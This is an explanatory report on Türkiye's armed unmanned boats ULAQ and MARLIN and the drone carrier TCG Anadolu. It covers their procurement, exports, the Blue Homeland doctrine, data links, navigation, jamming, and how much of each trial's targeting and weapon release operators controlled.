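# Türkiye's unmanned boats ULAQ and MARLIN and the drone carrier TCG Anadolu

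## The programmes, their builders and what Türkiye wants from them

Since 2018, Turkish companies have been developing armed unmanned surface vessels (USVs), boats that sail without a crew, and the Turkish Navy has had one in service since January 2024. Two designs, ULAQ and MARLIN, get most of the attention. Ares Shipyard in Antalya and the Ankara electronics firm Meteksan Defence make ULAQ. ASELSAN, the country's largest defence electronics company, makes MARLIN with Sefine Shipyard. The state agency for defence industries, SSB, runs the procurement.

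Türkiye also flies unmanned aircraft from a crewed ship, TCG Anadolu. It is an amphibious assault ship, which lands troops by helicopter and landing craft, and is the navy's largest vessel, as C4ISRNet noted in *Turkish navy receives unmanned surface vessel, three crewed ships* (2024). It is about 230 metres long, reaches some 20 knots and has a range of around 9,000 nautical miles. The Bayraktar TB3, an armed drone from the Turkish company Baykar, now flies from its flat deck.

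The boats are tiny by comparison. The figures below seem to originate with the builders and were published in Naval News' *Qatar Coast Guard takes delivery of first ULAQ Armed USV* for the export boat, TurDef's *Türkiye's ULAQ USV enters naval service with local engine* for the Turkish Navy's ULAQ, and the blog post *Marlin USV* (2024).

| | ULAQ 11 | ULAQ 12 | MARLIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 11 m | 12 m | 15 m |
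| Top speed | 35 knots | over 35 knots | 35 knots |
| Range | 400 km | over 400 nautical miles (740 km) | 400 nautical miles (740 km) |
| Gun | 12.7 mm | 7.62 or 12.7 mm | 12.7 mm |
| Position in late 2026 | in service with Qatar's coast guard | with the Turkish Navy since December 2025 | in Turkish service since January 2024 |

Range at sea depends heavily on speed. *Marlin USV* also lists an endurance of 72 hours for MARLIN. If the boat covers 400 nautical miles in that time, it averages less than six knots and spends most of a three-day patrol loitering.

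### Remote control and autonomous functions

Nearly everything written about these boats calls them "autonomous", a word that can mean very different things. Under remote control, an operator at a control station steers the boat or aims its gun. A radio or satellite data link carries camera and radar pictures to the station and the operator's commands back to the boat, so the operator cannot steer if the link fails.

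An autonomous function is a specific task that software carries out without a person steering. The simplest example is following a route. The operator marks points on a chart, and the software continually compares the boat's position with the line between them and corrects the steering and throttle. The boat can keep to the line even if its link to the operator drops for a while.

One boat can be both autonomous and remotely controlled. Naval News lists autonomous, semi-autonomous and remote-controlled modes for Qatar's ULAQ, yet operators in a shore station direct the boat and control its weapon. Calling a boat autonomous therefore means little without specifying which tasks the software performs, and publicity tends to leave this out. In November 2025 the Turkish magazine C4Defence wrote that a new MARLIN could "independently perform missions", and in the same sentence credited it with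 precise target engagement and autonomous navigation. The next sentence describes the gun mount as remotely controlled, which suggests that an operator controls the gun, but a hurried reader could still conclude that the boat chooses and shoots targets by itself.

### ULAQ and what the navy has received

Ares and Meteksan spent 2018 and 2019 on research and concept studies, according to TurDef's *Qatar Shows Interest into Ulaq*. Ares designed, built and fitted out ULAQ, while Meteksan integrated the remote command, autonomy and data link systems. The partners unveiled the prototype in October 2020 and launched it in February 2021. It fired guided missiles in a naval exercise that May.

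The name ULAQ now covers a whole family of boats. The builders sell a basic craft with interchangeable payloads, meaning the mission equipment a boat carries, and have shown versions from 6 to 15 metres long for harbour security, mine clearance, submarine hunting, electronic warfare and firefighting. According to Army Recognition's *EDEX 2025*, the brand became a separate company, ULAQ Global, in July 2025, which coordinates production and exports while the two parent firms help finance and manage it. The name ULAQ Global had already appeared in October 2024, as that of a joint venture, when Qatar placed its order.

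It is hard to establish how many ULAQs the Turkish Navy has. The programme began with prototypes, which SSB ordered from several shipyards under separate contracts, as Yaylali (2024) reported in *Türkiye's domestic USV development project makes progress* for the defence publisher Janes. By then, an anti-submarine ULAQ had finished the first phase of its acceptance tests at sea, and the navy expected to receive it before the end of 2024. It arrived a year late, at a ceremony in Istanbul that Naval News' *Turkish Navy receives new submarine, landing ship and USV during major ceremony* (2025) dates to 21 December 2025. The engine maker TÜMOSAN (2025) described the ceremony in a notice dated 20 December, so the earlier date is more likely.

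Sources disagree on ULAQ's status, so it is safest to call the boat "delivered". TurDef reported that it entered service that day. Yaylali's more careful report for Janes, *Türkiye brings new submarine, LCT into service, hoists flag on OPV*, lists ULAQ among the craft that had their flag hoisted, separately from the vessels that the navy commissioned. Naval News called ULAQ the navy's fifth type of USV in December, then called another boat, SANCAR, the fifth in February 2026.

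The public evidence supports only one boat, a 12-metre ULAQ. TurDef describes it as a combined anti-surface and anti-submarine craft, while Ares's chief executive, Oğuzhan Pehlivanlı, has called the Turkish configuration an anti-surface boat with an optional anti-submarine payload. That would explain why some reports mention two variants. Army Recognition writes of Turkish orders "in the dozens", but names no contract or official. There is also no confirmation for ULAQ KAMA, a one-way attack boat, which is a USV that carries an explosive charge and destroys itself against its target. TurDef's *ULAQ 12 ASuW and KAMA Enter Turkish Naval Inventory in 2025* reported that Pehlivanlı expected the navy to have it by the end of 2025. Yeni Akit's *Kamikaze İDA ULAQ-6 KAMA denizlerde fırtına gibi esiyor* (2026) reported that in November 2026 ULAQ Global was still presenting a version of it as the first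 product in a new series.

The larger order for one-way attack boats pairs Ares with a different partner, ASELSAN. *Turkey to buy 100 one-way explosive naval drones for swarm attacks* (Yaylali, 2026) reported that a government committee had decided in February to buy about 100. ASELSAN and Ares would supply 40 of a new type called TUFAN, and two other teams would supply 32 boats each. The total is 104 because the navy wants to use them in groups of four. TUFAN is 8.1 metres long, and ASELSAN claims a top speed of more than 50 knots. Ares said in August 2026 that it had completed sea trials, but *TUFAN Kamikaze USV Launched at TEKNOFEST Mavi Vatan 2026* (Ozberk, 2026) noted that neither company had announced a purchase or a delivery date.

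### MARLIN

ASELSAN and Sefine announced MARLIN in 2021 and took it to two NATO exercises in Portugal the following year. It entered Turkish service on 19 January 2024, at a ceremony in Sefine's yard in Yalova. A later Janes article by Yaylali dates this to February, but the January date is right, because the defence ministry confirmed the commissioning that day, as Tringham reported in *Turkish Navy commissions four new vessels into the fleet*, and several outlets covered the ceremony as it happened.

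The navy registered the boat as TCB-1101. Turkish warships carry the prefix TCG, for "ship of the Republic of Türkiye". TCB stands for the navy as a whole, and the navy otherwise uses it for aircraft, helicopters and remotely operated underwater vehicles. *Marlin USV* infers that the navy regards the boat as equipment, and notes that this could matter after a collision, when lawyers would have to decide whether a vessel had been involved.

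TCB-1101 specialises in electronic warfare, which means detecting, jamming or deceiving an opponent's radar and radio. According to Army Recognition's *Türkiye's Aselsan Marlin USV Brings New EW and ISR Power*, one of its two main systems detects and locates radars, and the other jams them or feeds them false targets. President Erdoğan called the boat the first of its kind in the world at the ceremony, and ASELSAN still makes much the same claim, though as customer and manufacturer both have an interest in promoting it. In May 2024 the boat joined surface warships in a national exercise for the first time and spent three days on electronic warfare and reconnaissance. The defence ministry said that operators had controlled it by satellite, also for the first time (Tringham, 2024, *Marlin USV deploys with surface warships for first time*).

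ASELSAN has since offered the hull for other roles. Kumar (2024) reported that it showed an anti-submarine version with a towed sonar in Kuala Lumpur that same month, with sea trials planned for later in the year. In November 2025 the head of SSB, Haluk Görgün, announced that a boat called MARLIN 100 EW had completed its tests. C4Defence calls it a new-generation platform but does not describe the tests or any delivery. TCB-1101 already carried electronic warfare equipment, so it is unclear what the new boat adds.

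### Exports

Qatar is the only foreign customer known to be operating one of these boats. Its interior ministry announced a QAR 21.3 million ($5.85 million) order for one ULAQ 11 for the coast guard on 30 October 2024. A Qatari general said the ministry would test the boat, suggest changes and consider buying more if it proved effective, as Najib reported in *Qatar orders Turkish Ulaq USV*. The boat arrived that December and took about a year to pass its acceptance procedures.

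In January 2026, Pehlivanlı gave a higher number, telling Breaking Defense that Qatar's coast guard operates two ULAQs (*Turkish shipbuilder to launch ARES Naval in Saudi Arabia with two shipyards*, 2026). The only order with a published price covers one boat. The other could be a trial craft or an unannounced purchase. He also said that Ares was still waiting for Qatar's decision on larger versions.

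The Saudi business so far consists of framework agreements. In February 2026 ULAQ Global signed an agreement with SAMI Autonomous, a state-owned Saudi firm, on designing, producing and maintaining unmanned vessels in Saudi Arabia. TRT World's *Türkiye's maiden unmanned surface vessel secures Saudi partnership* (2026) mentions no sum or number of boats. Ares separately plans to set up a Saudi company with a local partner and shipyards in Dammam and Jeddah to build and repair naval craft in general.

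ASELSAN's newest partner is Chile. In Santiago on 1 December 2026, the company and the state shipbuilder ASMAR presented KAUX, a boat they designed together, and signed an agreement to develop and produce it. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Aselsan expands maritime cooperation with Chile*, KAUX is electric and 6.3 metres long, with a top speed of 25 knots and up to 24 hours of endurance, and ASELSAN did not disclose the deal's value.

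The largest published figure is $171 million, for contracts to supply communication systems and USV payloads to Asia-Pacific customers. ASELSAN announced the contracts in January 2026, according to Daily Sabah's *Türkiye increases its footprint in naval drone exports* (2026). Their total value is nearly thirty times that of the Qatari order. The article doesn't break down the total between the two, so the share that will end up on unmanned boats could be modest. On present evidence, though, the export money is in electronics, with very little in complete boats.

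### What officials and builders want

During Denizkurdu-I/2026, an exercise with about 100 naval vessels and 14,000 personnel, the navy's commander, Admiral Ercüment Tatlıoğlu, said he wants a "hybrid" fleet in which crewed and uncrewed craft reinforce each other. One attraction is that fewer sailors would need to enter dangerous water. In *Denizkurdu-I/2026*, Ozberk (2026) sketches how such a fleet might work: a drone searches ahead, a USV scouts where the risk is highest, a crewed ship commands from behind and a one-way boat makes the attack. Ozberk, who served 16 years in the Turkish Navy, is sympathetic to the idea but says that only the parts have been shown to work, not the integrated force. A commentary in Naval News is less enthusiastic, describing the exercises as mainly demonstrations and testbeds and judging the use of unmanned boats in naval warfare to be at "an early, exploratory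 stage".

Türkiye's second aim is domestic production. At the ULAQ handover Erdoğan spoke of a new era for the navy. Naval News reported that a Turkish engine had raised the boat's domestic content above 90 per cent, but Army Recognition described 90 per cent as an objective that same month. Ocean News' *Turkey Takes Its Unmanned Systems Ambition to the Seas* (2026) describes continuing work to replace foreign content in propulsion, power management, mission computers and autonomy equipment. It is unclear whether the 90 per cent counts parts, weight or cost, so one can't say how badly an embargo would hurt, and a single foreign computer might matter more than the whole hull. Whatever the figure, a navy is better off if it can repair and reprogram its own boats without asking a foreign supplier.

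The third aim is territorial. "Blue Homeland", a doctrine that Turkish naval officers have promoted since 2006, treats wide areas of the Black Sea, the Aegean and the Eastern Mediterranean as Turkish maritime jurisdiction. Greece and Cyprus reject it, citing the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, which gives inhabited islands a continental shelf and an exclusive economic zone. Türkiye has not joined the convention, and argues that islands close to its coast should not cut its mainland off from the sea. Officials openly tie the boats to this dispute. The ceremony at which MARLIN entered service was titled "Power in the Blue Homeland", according to STM's *Turkish Navy's new ships take their roles, bolstering naval strength*, and Görgün greeted the MARLIN 100 EW tests with the words "Our path is the Blue Homeland."

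The boats would let the navy watch more water with fewer people, and it could use one like MARLIN to listen for radars near a contested island instead of sending a frigate. But in a disputed zone the navy also needs boarding parties and ships that other states recognise as ships, and TCB-1101 provides neither. Ramming or seizing a crewless boat kills no one aboard, so a clash might stay small, but someone might also be more tempted to start one.

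### What the Black Sea war has taught

Supporters of unmanned boats point first to Ukraine. It had almost no conventional surface fleet, but it used shore-based anti-ship missiles and cheap one-way attack boats together, and Russia moved its most valuable Black Sea warships east to Novorossiysk, as Ozberk (2026) recounts in *The first USV duel*. This is strong evidence for one-way attack boats such as TUFAN. It is much less relevant to ULAQ 12 and MARLIN, which are supposed to patrol, use their sensors or guns, and return.

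There is now a combat example of that kind of reusable armed boat. On 12 September 2026 Ukraine's navy announced that one of its USVs, a Sargan-3000 with a 12.7 mm machine gun on a remote mount, had destroyed a Russian unmanned boat. ULAQ and MARLIN carry guns of the same calibre. Ozberk takes the fight as proof that robotic warfare at sea has arrived, but that is a lot to conclude from one engagement known from Ukrainian footage and a Ukrainian account, and he leaves open whether the clash was unscripted. The footage also can't show whether the gun was autonomous, because it would look the same on film whether software aimed it or an operator did so through a camera.

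Cheap weapons also work against cheap boats. At a Turkish exercise off Antalya in October 2026, a small drone piloted through its onboard camera destroyed a one-way attack boat, according to Anadolu Agency's *Milli İnsansız Deniz Sistemleri Tatbikatı-2026'nın "Seçkin Gözlemci Günü" tamamlandı* (2026). Ukraine succeeded in denying waters to a stronger fleet, but the Blue Homeland doctrine calls for a lasting and visible presence in waters that neighbours also claim. One-way attack boats can't provide that presence because they are destroyed when used.

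## How ULAQ and MARLIN are steered

An operator and onboard software share the steering of ULAQ and MARLIN. The software combines the operator's commands with readings from radar, cameras and satellite positioning, then sets the engines and steering gear.

### The control station

ULAQ's first control station was a vehicle the size of a minivan. Otonom Haber's *Coastal control station works of the unmanned vessel with a gun* (2021) describes a captain's console for running the boat and a gunner's console for its missiles. If each console has its own operator, one boat needs two people, plus relief operators on a long patrol.

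The captain can prepare a mission before departure or change it under way, using weather data and AIS, the radio signals by which ships report their identity, position and course. The station offers remote control and, as on Qatar's ULAQ, semi-autonomous and fully autonomous modes. Otonom Haber doesn't define these two modes, but "semi-autonomous" usually means that the operator sets a route for software to follow, and "fully autonomous" that the operator only supervises. Ares similarly told Baird Maritime, for its *VESSEL REVIEW* of ULAQ, that an operator can take direct control or monitor the boat while it runs in "fully autonomous mode".

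The partners later showed a station on a six-wheeled vehicle, as Karle reported in *DIMDEX 2022*. Unmanned Systems Technology's supplier page *ULAQ USV* also lists portable and fixed stations, on land or aboard other vessels.

MARLIN's control station fits in a portable container. According to ASELSAN's brochure *Unmanned Surface Vehicle MARLIN* (2023), the operator uses it to plan and run the voyage, control the payload and watch live images. Army Recognition reported in October 2025 that ASELSAN also describes one operator supervising several boats. That can only work if software does most of the steering. ASELSAN hasn't published how many boats one person has actually supervised, or how often that person had to intervene.

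### The data link and the horizon

The radio frequencies that carry live video travel in nearly straight lines, while the sea curves away beneath them. Two antennas therefore lose sight of each other at a distance that depends on their heights:

distance in km ≈ 4.12 × (√h1 + √h2), with h1 and h2 in metres.

The factor 4.12 comes from the Earth's radius, which engineers increase by a third in the calculation because air bends radio waves slightly downwards. This bending puts the radio horizon a little beyond the visible one.

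With a 4-metre antenna on the boat and a 25-metre mast ashore, the radio horizon is about 29 km (4.12 × (√4 + √25)). ULAQ would cover that distance in 27 minutes at its top speed of 35 knots. Naval Technology (2021) gives the boat a range of 400 km, so it could travel 200 km out and still return, which is about seven times the radio horizon.

Extra height helps, but slowly:

| Position of the other antenna | Height | Reach to a 4 m antenna on the boat |
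|---|---|---|
| Mast ashore or on a ship | 25 m | 29 km |
| Coastal hill | 300 m | 80 km |
| Drone | 2,200 m | 201 km |
| Drone flying higher | 5,000 m | 300 km |

Naval Technology credits ULAQ's shore station with a line-of-sight link of more than 200 km, which seems odd because that range would require an antenna on a fair-sized mountain. The figure probably describes a link with an aircraft at one end, since Otonom Haber reports that Meteksan developed the link, AKSON, for reconnaissance aircraft. ULAQ has a telescopic mast, but raising its antenna from 4 to 9 metres would add only about 4 km to the range.

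A drone can relay signals between a station and a boat that are out of each other's sight. During an exercise in April 2026, the Turkish military used ANKA and AKSUNGUR drones as communications relays, according to *Mavi Vatan 2026 Exercise Conducted* (2026). In another test, a Bayraktar TB3's data link carried commands to an attack boat, Naval News reported in *Turkish Navy Performs Coordinated UxV Attack during one-of-a-kind Exercise*. But a boat controlled this way depends on a drone staying overhead, and on another replacing it when it runs short of fuel.

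Satellite links are not limited by the horizon. Yaylali (2022) lists one alongside AKSON for the anti-submarine ULAQ. MARLIN has broadband and narrowband satellite links, direct radio, and a 4G connection that is useful only near the coast. A broadband link can carry video, while a narrowband one is better suited to commands and position reports.

If an operator controls the boat through a geostationary satellite, some 35,800 km up, a picture takes about a quarter of a second to reach the operator and the command takes as long to return. At 35 knots the boat travels 9 metres in that half-second, nearly ULAQ's length, and video processing adds to the delay. The delay hardly matters when the operator is setting a route, but it does when they are steering directly to avoid a fishing boat. The defence ministry said that operators controlled MARLIN by satellite in May 2024, which could mean that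 they set its route or that they steered it directly.

### Radar, cameras and position

ULAQ's prototype carried a navigation radar, a depth sounder, day and night cameras, and a mast-mounted sensor that tracks objects in visible light and infrared. The anti-submarine version was to add lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. MARLIN has radar, an AIS receiver, cameras, and a sonar for detecting obstacles in the water. *Unmanned Surface Vehicle (MARLIN)*, a data sheet from the Turkish shipyard group TAIS Shipyards, also lists two kinds of compass and a log, which measures speed through the water.

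The boats need several kinds of sensor because each one misses something. Radar can detect a freighter at long range in the dark but can lose a small wooden boat among waves. AIS shows only vessels that transmit, and spray or fog can block a camera's view. Both makers say their boats use sensor fusion, in which software combines the readings into one picture of the surroundings.

In an October 2025 test, image-recognition software on MARLIN sorted floating objects into mines and harmless things such as driftwood and pieces of net, according to Daily Sabah's *Turkish armed unmanned vessel gains mine warfare capability* (2025). Recognizing these objects would also help a boat avoid debris, but the article doesn't mention MARLIN changing course by itself.

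### Following a route and avoiding collisions

A 2025 slide deck, ASELSAN's *Unmanned Vehicle (UxV) Solutions for Naval Warfare*, shows a shared software design for the company's boats. Perception software identifies objects in the sensor data. A path planner then plots a course that suits the mission and avoids obstacles, and a controller turns this course into speed and heading commands.

ASELSAN doesn't publish its steering method, but a common one is to aim the boat at a point on the planned line some distance ahead. If the boat is 20 metres off the line and the point is 100 metres further along, the boat turns about 11 degrees towards the line, and the correction shrinks as it gets closer. ASELSAN calls its controller "adaptive", presumably meaning it adjusts to speed and waves, since a boat responds to steering very differently at 35 knots than at five.

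Avoiding other vessels is harder. The software has to predict how close another vessel will come and, if the gap is too small, choose a manoeuvre that the other captain will understand. The international collision regulations (COLREG) govern that choice. For example, when two powered vessels cross, the one with the other on its right normally gives way, and should do so early and obviously. A powered vessel must also keep clear of vessels that are fishing, so the software has to recognise what the other vessel is doing as well as where it is. The rules also allow a captain to depart from them to avoid immediate danger, and this exception is difficult to program.

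The makers say they have dealt with this. Unmanned Systems Technology advertises "COLREG-compliant collision avoidance" for ULAQ, and ASELSAN's slides list COLREG among the specifications for its vehicles. According to MARLIN's brochure, the boat detects fixed and moving obstacles and replans its path, by day and night. None of these sources gives test results, and there are no public figures for how many vessels either boat has avoided, how closely it passed them or how often an operator took over. ULAQ's acceptance tests may have covered some of this, but their results aren't public either.

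A NATO exercise in October 2023 gives a little indirect evidence of how ULAQ is steered. Two ULAQs worked alongside a frigate, coast guard boats and a drone. According to Army Recognition, the Maritime Security Centre of Excellence, a NATO-accredited body in Istanbul, noted that crewed and uncrewed systems could operate without significant interference. "Interference" might mean boats getting in each other's way or radio signals disrupting each other, and the report doesn't make clear whether operators were steering the ULAQs.

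In 2026 Ocean News reported that ULAQ's builders were still doing "significant work" to raise its autonomy levels and add backup systems, based especially on feedback from Qatar. The article calls feedback from the field positive and doesn't list any faults, but Qatar evidently found things to improve.

### Engines and rough water

Both boats steer by changing the direction of their thrust. ULAQ's prototype had one diesel engine and a stern drive, a steerable propeller unit at the back. Yaylali reported that the anti-submarine version has diesel engines and water jets, which push the boat with a stream of water and steer it with a swivelling nozzle. MARLIN has two diesels, and TAIS Shipyards offers it with water jets or with drives that rotate to direct their thrust. Its dynamic positioning system is designed to control the propulsion automatically, keeping the boat over one spot while the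 operator does something else.

Spare machinery matters more on an unmanned boat than on a crewed one because nobody is aboard to clear a blocked jet or restart an engine. The Norwegian Mariner, another USV, has electric thrusters that can hold it in place if its water jet clogs, according to Uncrewed Systems. Norwegian authorities also demanded backups in case one data link after another failed, so Mariner carries three. MARLIN's two engines and four types of data link offer some of the same protection in theory. ULAQ's single-engined prototype would have drifted after an engine failure, unless it had other propulsion that its makers didn't mention.

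Naval Technology says that ULAQ can operate in sea state 5, with waves of roughly 2.5 to 4 metres, and survive sea state 6. Naval News reported in 2022 that MARLIN can work in sea state 4 and travel in sea state 5. Army Recognition later wrote that MARLIN had withstood rough conditions off Portugal that year, validating its autonomy and data links, but gave no wave heights or other measurements. Waves also affect communications, because a 4-metre antenna has little clearance when the boat is in a trough between 4-metre crests.

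Neither maker has published how long its boat can run without an operator's help. MARLIN's 72-hour endurance is only the time it can stay at sea.

### Jamming and lost contact

An opponent can jam the data link, the satellite positioning or both. Baird Maritime reports that ULAQ's link is encrypted and resists jamming, so that only the boat's own station can operate it. Encryption keeps out a stranger's commands, but it doesn't stop radio noise from blocking the real operator's. Getting those through requires a stronger signal, one that changes frequency more readily, or another link. MARLIN has several kinds of link, so a jammer that blocks its direct radio may not affect its satellite connection. MARLIN's own jammers work against radars, so they don't protect these links.

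Satellite positioning is easy to jam because the signals are very faint when they reach the sea. MARLIN carries an anti-jam receiver called KARETTA. Such receivers typically combine the signals from several small antennas so that noise from the jammer's direction cancels out. This works against only a limited number of jammers, and ASELSAN's brochure doesn't give KARETTA's limit.

If the receiver fails anyway, MARLIN can use its inertial navigation system, which measures the boat's acceleration and rotation and calculates its position from the last known point. Small errors build up over time, and the brochure doesn't give the drift rate. A compass and speed log can check the position, but they measure movement through the water, so an undetected one-knot current would put their estimate out by a nautical mile (1.85 km) every hour. An error of that size is dangerous near rocks or a disputed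 boundary, though tolerable in open sea.

A boat can also navigate by camera. Karle (2023), in *IDEF 2023*, reported that the one-way attack boat ULAQ KAMA could run in a fully autonomous mode "using visual navigation". Near land, software can compare the camera's view with known landmarks. Far from shore there are no landmarks, but a camera could still keep the boat pointed at a ship. There are no published test results for KAMA's system, and no sign that the larger ULAQs use it.

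A boat needs instructions set beforehand for when contact fails. OECI, a US ocean exploration consortium, describes automated routines for such cases as a normal part of the support for remotely run vessels. The boat could stop, circle, go home or carry on. Each choice has risks. For example, a boat that stops will drift and is easy to seize, and one that carries on can't be called back.

In its brochure, ASELSAN promises "autonomous operation capability in any GNSS and communication interruption" (GNSS is satellite positioning). The brochure doesn't specify which tasks continue, for how long, or whether the operator can choose the behaviour in advance. Army Recognition says that KAMA can keep searching for targets after losing contact. The makers of the ULAQ and MARLIN patrol boats haven't published any procedure for losing contact.

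### The Albatros-S trial

The most ambitious public claims about self-steering concern not ULAQ or MARLIN but Albatros-S, a 7-metre ASELSAN boat designed to move in groups. After a first demonstration in August 2021, two Albatros-S boats sailed in June 2022 with a larger Sefine boat called MİR, as Naval News reported in *Turkey’s Aselsan demonstrates new swarm USV capabilities* (2022). MİR led the group, which intercepted a boat playing a foreign intruder.

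On 13 December 2022 SSB released a video of eight Albatros-S boats. Daily Sabah's *Türkiye touts herd feature of its unmanned maritime vessels* (2022) says the video showed them detecting a target automatically, approaching it with different manoeuvres and driving it off. The boats communicate through a mesh network, in which each can relay messages for the others, and this extends their communication range. If their antennas are 2 metres above the water, neighbouring boats can be almost 12 km apart, and eight boats in a line could relay a message over about 80 km.

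Hürriyet Daily News' *Aselsan developing UMVs performing in droves* credited Albatros-S with sailing in formation without central control or user intervention. İsmail Demir, then head of SSB, made a narrower claim, which translations word differently. In Daily Sabah's version the group "shares sub-tasks", while in Defence Turkey's *ASELSAN Demonstrates Swarm Capability with 8 ALBATROS-S USVs* (2023) the boats "share orders". Dividing a task requires software to decide which boat does what, whereas passing on an order only requires a working radio.

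The video is decent evidence that eight boats could move close together without colliding, at least for the length of the clips and in that day's sea conditions. But as with the footage of the Ukrainian gun boat, film can't show how the boats were controlled. The same formation could come from eight operators with remote controls, routes one person drew beforehand, seven boats copying a leader, or software on each boat reacting to its neighbours. An edited film also can't show how many attempts failed. A better test would be to cut one boat's link or put an unexpected obstacle in the way, then publish the steering records along with the film.

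People had a clearer role in a later trial in October 2023, when eight Albatros-S boats attacked a 22-metre target ship off Mersin. According to Naval News' *SINKEX*, a drone found the ship and the control station then directed the group towards it. The boats may well have kept their own spacing on the way.

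## How the boats find targets and release weapons

An attack takes four steps: a sensor detects an object, a person or software identifies it, someone decides to attack, and a command releases the weapon. A boat can automate one step and leave the rest to an operator. For example, MARLIN's software has recognised a drifting mine, but an operator on land fired the boat's first missile.

| Trial | Detecting | Identifying | Deciding | Releasing |
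|---|---|---|---|---|
| ULAQ, Cirit missiles, May 2021 | target known beforehand | target known beforehand | people, beforehand | operator in a van |
| ULAQ, 12.7 mm gun, reported January 2022 | not reported | not reported | not reported | operator, by remote control |
| MARLIN, Kuzgun-KY missile, March 2023 | no target reported | no target reported | people, beforehand | operator on land |
| MARLIN, drifting mine, October 2025 | software | software | not reported | not reported |
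| MARLIN, laying a Malaman mine, August 2026 | not needed | not needed | people, when planning the mission | operator in one mode, software in the other |

### ULAQ's missiles and gun

ULAQ's prototype first fired live weapons off Antalya in May 2021. In the main test, on 27 May, it launched two Cirit missiles at a stationary target on a small island 4 km away, half the missile's stated maximum range. Janes reported that the makers' video shows both missiles hitting the target. The boat's operators worked from a van, while representatives of the Turkish Navy, the coast guard and Qatar's armed forces watched.

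Cirit homes in on laser light reflected from its target, so a laser has to stay on the target until the missile arrives. Janes doesn't mention where the laser was, or whether a person or tracking software kept it on the target. The trial tested only the last step, against a stationary target whose location everyone knew. On patrol, an operator would first have to find one boat among many and judge from a camera picture whether the people aboard were hostile.

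ULAQ's makers announced in January 2022 that the boat had completed firing tests with a 12.7 mm machine gun. Ball (2022), in *ULAQ USV Completes Firing Tests with New Weapon System*, calls the gun "remote-controlled" but gives no targets, distances or hit rates.

Even a remotely controlled gun usually needs some automation to aim, though the operator still chooses the target. The operator watches through a camera on the mount and puts a crosshair on the target. Motors cancel out the boat's rolling, because an aiming error of one degree would put a shot 17 metres wide at a kilometre. A bullet takes about a second and a half to travel that far, and a target boat doing 30 knots moves more than 20 metres in that time, so a computer often calculates how far ahead to aim.

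The clearest public account of who decides whether ULAQ fires its weapons concerns the anti-submarine version. SSB's İsmail Demir announced that this version would carry torpedoes and missiles, and TurDef reported that it would patrol by itself while the operator decided on the use of any weapon. Demir also promised in the announcement to make ULAQ "fully autonomous", which is consistent with TurDef's report if the phrase refers only to sailing. This was a plan for a boat still in development, so it doesn't show what rules the navy follows now.

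The operator's control over what gets hit also depends on the weapon. A bullet goes where the operator aimed it, but a homing torpedo searches for a target with its own sonar after launch. If it finds a different submarine from the one the operator intended to hit, the operator may be unable to stop it.

### MARLIN's jammers and missiles

MARLIN carried an electronic warfare payload at NATO's Dynamic Messenger exercise in Portugal in September 2022, according to Yaylali's *Marlin armed USV fires Kuzgun-KY missile*. Tringham reported that it carried one again in the Turkish exercise of May 2024, during a phase for practising operations against several kinds of threat at once. Neither Yaylali nor Tringham identifies the radars involved or states that MARLIN jammed any of them, so it may only have picked up their signals.

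Jamming goes through the same four steps, but much faster. A receiver picks up radar pulses, and software typically compares their frequency and timing with a library of known radars. An operator can then decide whether to jam, but only electronics can time the signals precisely enough. A radar calculates distance from the delay of an echo, and each microsecond of delay adds 150 metres. To place a false target 1.5 km behind a real one, the jammer has to return a copy of the pulse 10 microseconds after the real echo. It isn't clear whether MARLIN's operator approves jamming for each radar or gives the equipment general permission.

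A person was more clearly involved in the boat's first missile launch. Video Demir published on 28 March 2023 showed MARLIN firing a Kuzgun-KY, a solid-fuel missile, in the Gulf of Saros. Yaylali reported that an operator fired it remotely from a station on land and that a launcher had replaced the electronic warfare payload. The web article *A revolution at sea from ASELSAN and SEFİNE Shipyard* dates the shot to 6 March and calls it a "ballistic launch", which normally means that the missile flies without guidance. Such a test can show that the missile leaves the boat cleanly and that the boat survives the blast, but not that the boat can hit a ship with it.

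In 2025 MARLIN appeared at the IDEF arms fair in Istanbul with launchers for Çakır, a cruise missile from the Turkish company Roketsan. DefenseMirror's *Turkey Integrates Cakır Cruise Missile into Marlin Armed Unmanned Marine Vehicle* (2025) describes the missile as integrated. Some months later, however, Azman (2025), in *MARLIN USV Optically Detects Drifting Mine with AI Assist*, still expected the first test firing "in the near future".

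With the Çakır cruise missile, MARLIN could attack ships beyond the horizon, where its own cameras can't see, so a drone or another vessel would have to find and identify the target. Operators can use the missile's data link to change the target or abort the attack in flight, according to DefenseMirror. They could therefore reconsider an attack after launch, as long as the link worked and someone was still watching the target.

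### Recognising a drifting mine

MARLIN's best-documented use of AI was in October 2025, at a NATO technology event hosted by Istanbul Technical University's maritime faculty. Software on the boat searched for drifting mines in pictures from its existing cameras. Mines that have broken loose endanger merchant ships in the Black Sea and are hard to see because they float low in the water.

The software first flags anything unusual on the surface. It then compares the object's shape, surroundings and "frequency signature" with the types of object it has learned, Daily Sabah reported. In image processing, "frequency" usually describes how quickly brightness changes across a picture, so a smooth steel ball would have a different signature from a tangled net.

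Sefine's research centre, SİSAM, trained the model on real and synthetic data. Synthetic images help because photographs of drifting mines are scarce, but a model trained on them can make errors when real scenes include details the images lack, such as weed on the casing or glare from a low sun. Daily Sabah reports that the model can distinguish mines from harmless objects with "high accuracy", but gives no error rates.

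Those rates matter because mines are rare. Suppose a boat passes 1,000 floating objects, two of them mines, and its software correctly classifies 95 per cent of both mines and harmless objects. It will probably find both mines but also raise about 50 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 26 will be real. That is tolerable if an operator looks at each picture, but it is a poor basis for shooting automatically.

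MARLIN has already taken part with drones from the Turkish company STM in a demonstration of destroying drifting mines, according to Azman, who doesn't report who approved the strike. SİSAM is now turning to underwater mines. In May 2026 it signed a memorandum with Canada's Kraken Robotics, under which it intends to develop automatic target recognition for a towed sonar, Yaylali reported in *Sefine signs MoU with Kraken Robotics for sonar integration* (2026).

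### Laying a mine that chooses its own target

MARLIN has been used to lay mines as well as look for them. In August 2026, near the naval base at Erdek, it released a training version of Malaman, a Turkish seabed mine, once under remote control and once autonomously. *Marlin USV demonstrates mine-laying capability* (Yaylali, 2026) reports that the developers had spent about 12 months on the release gear and software. MARLIN can carry 4,000 kg and a Malaman weighs at least 600 kg, so the boat could carry six at most, and fewer once the release gear is counted.

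Autonomous mine-laying does not require the software to choose a target. Naval News' *Türkiye’s MARLIN USV Demonstrates Mine-Laying Capability With MALAMAN* mentions mission-planning interfaces, which suggests that people choose the positions and the boat sails to them and drops the mines, much as it would follow a route. The main risk is that a mine laid in the wrong place could threaten neutral shipping or the navy's own vessels.

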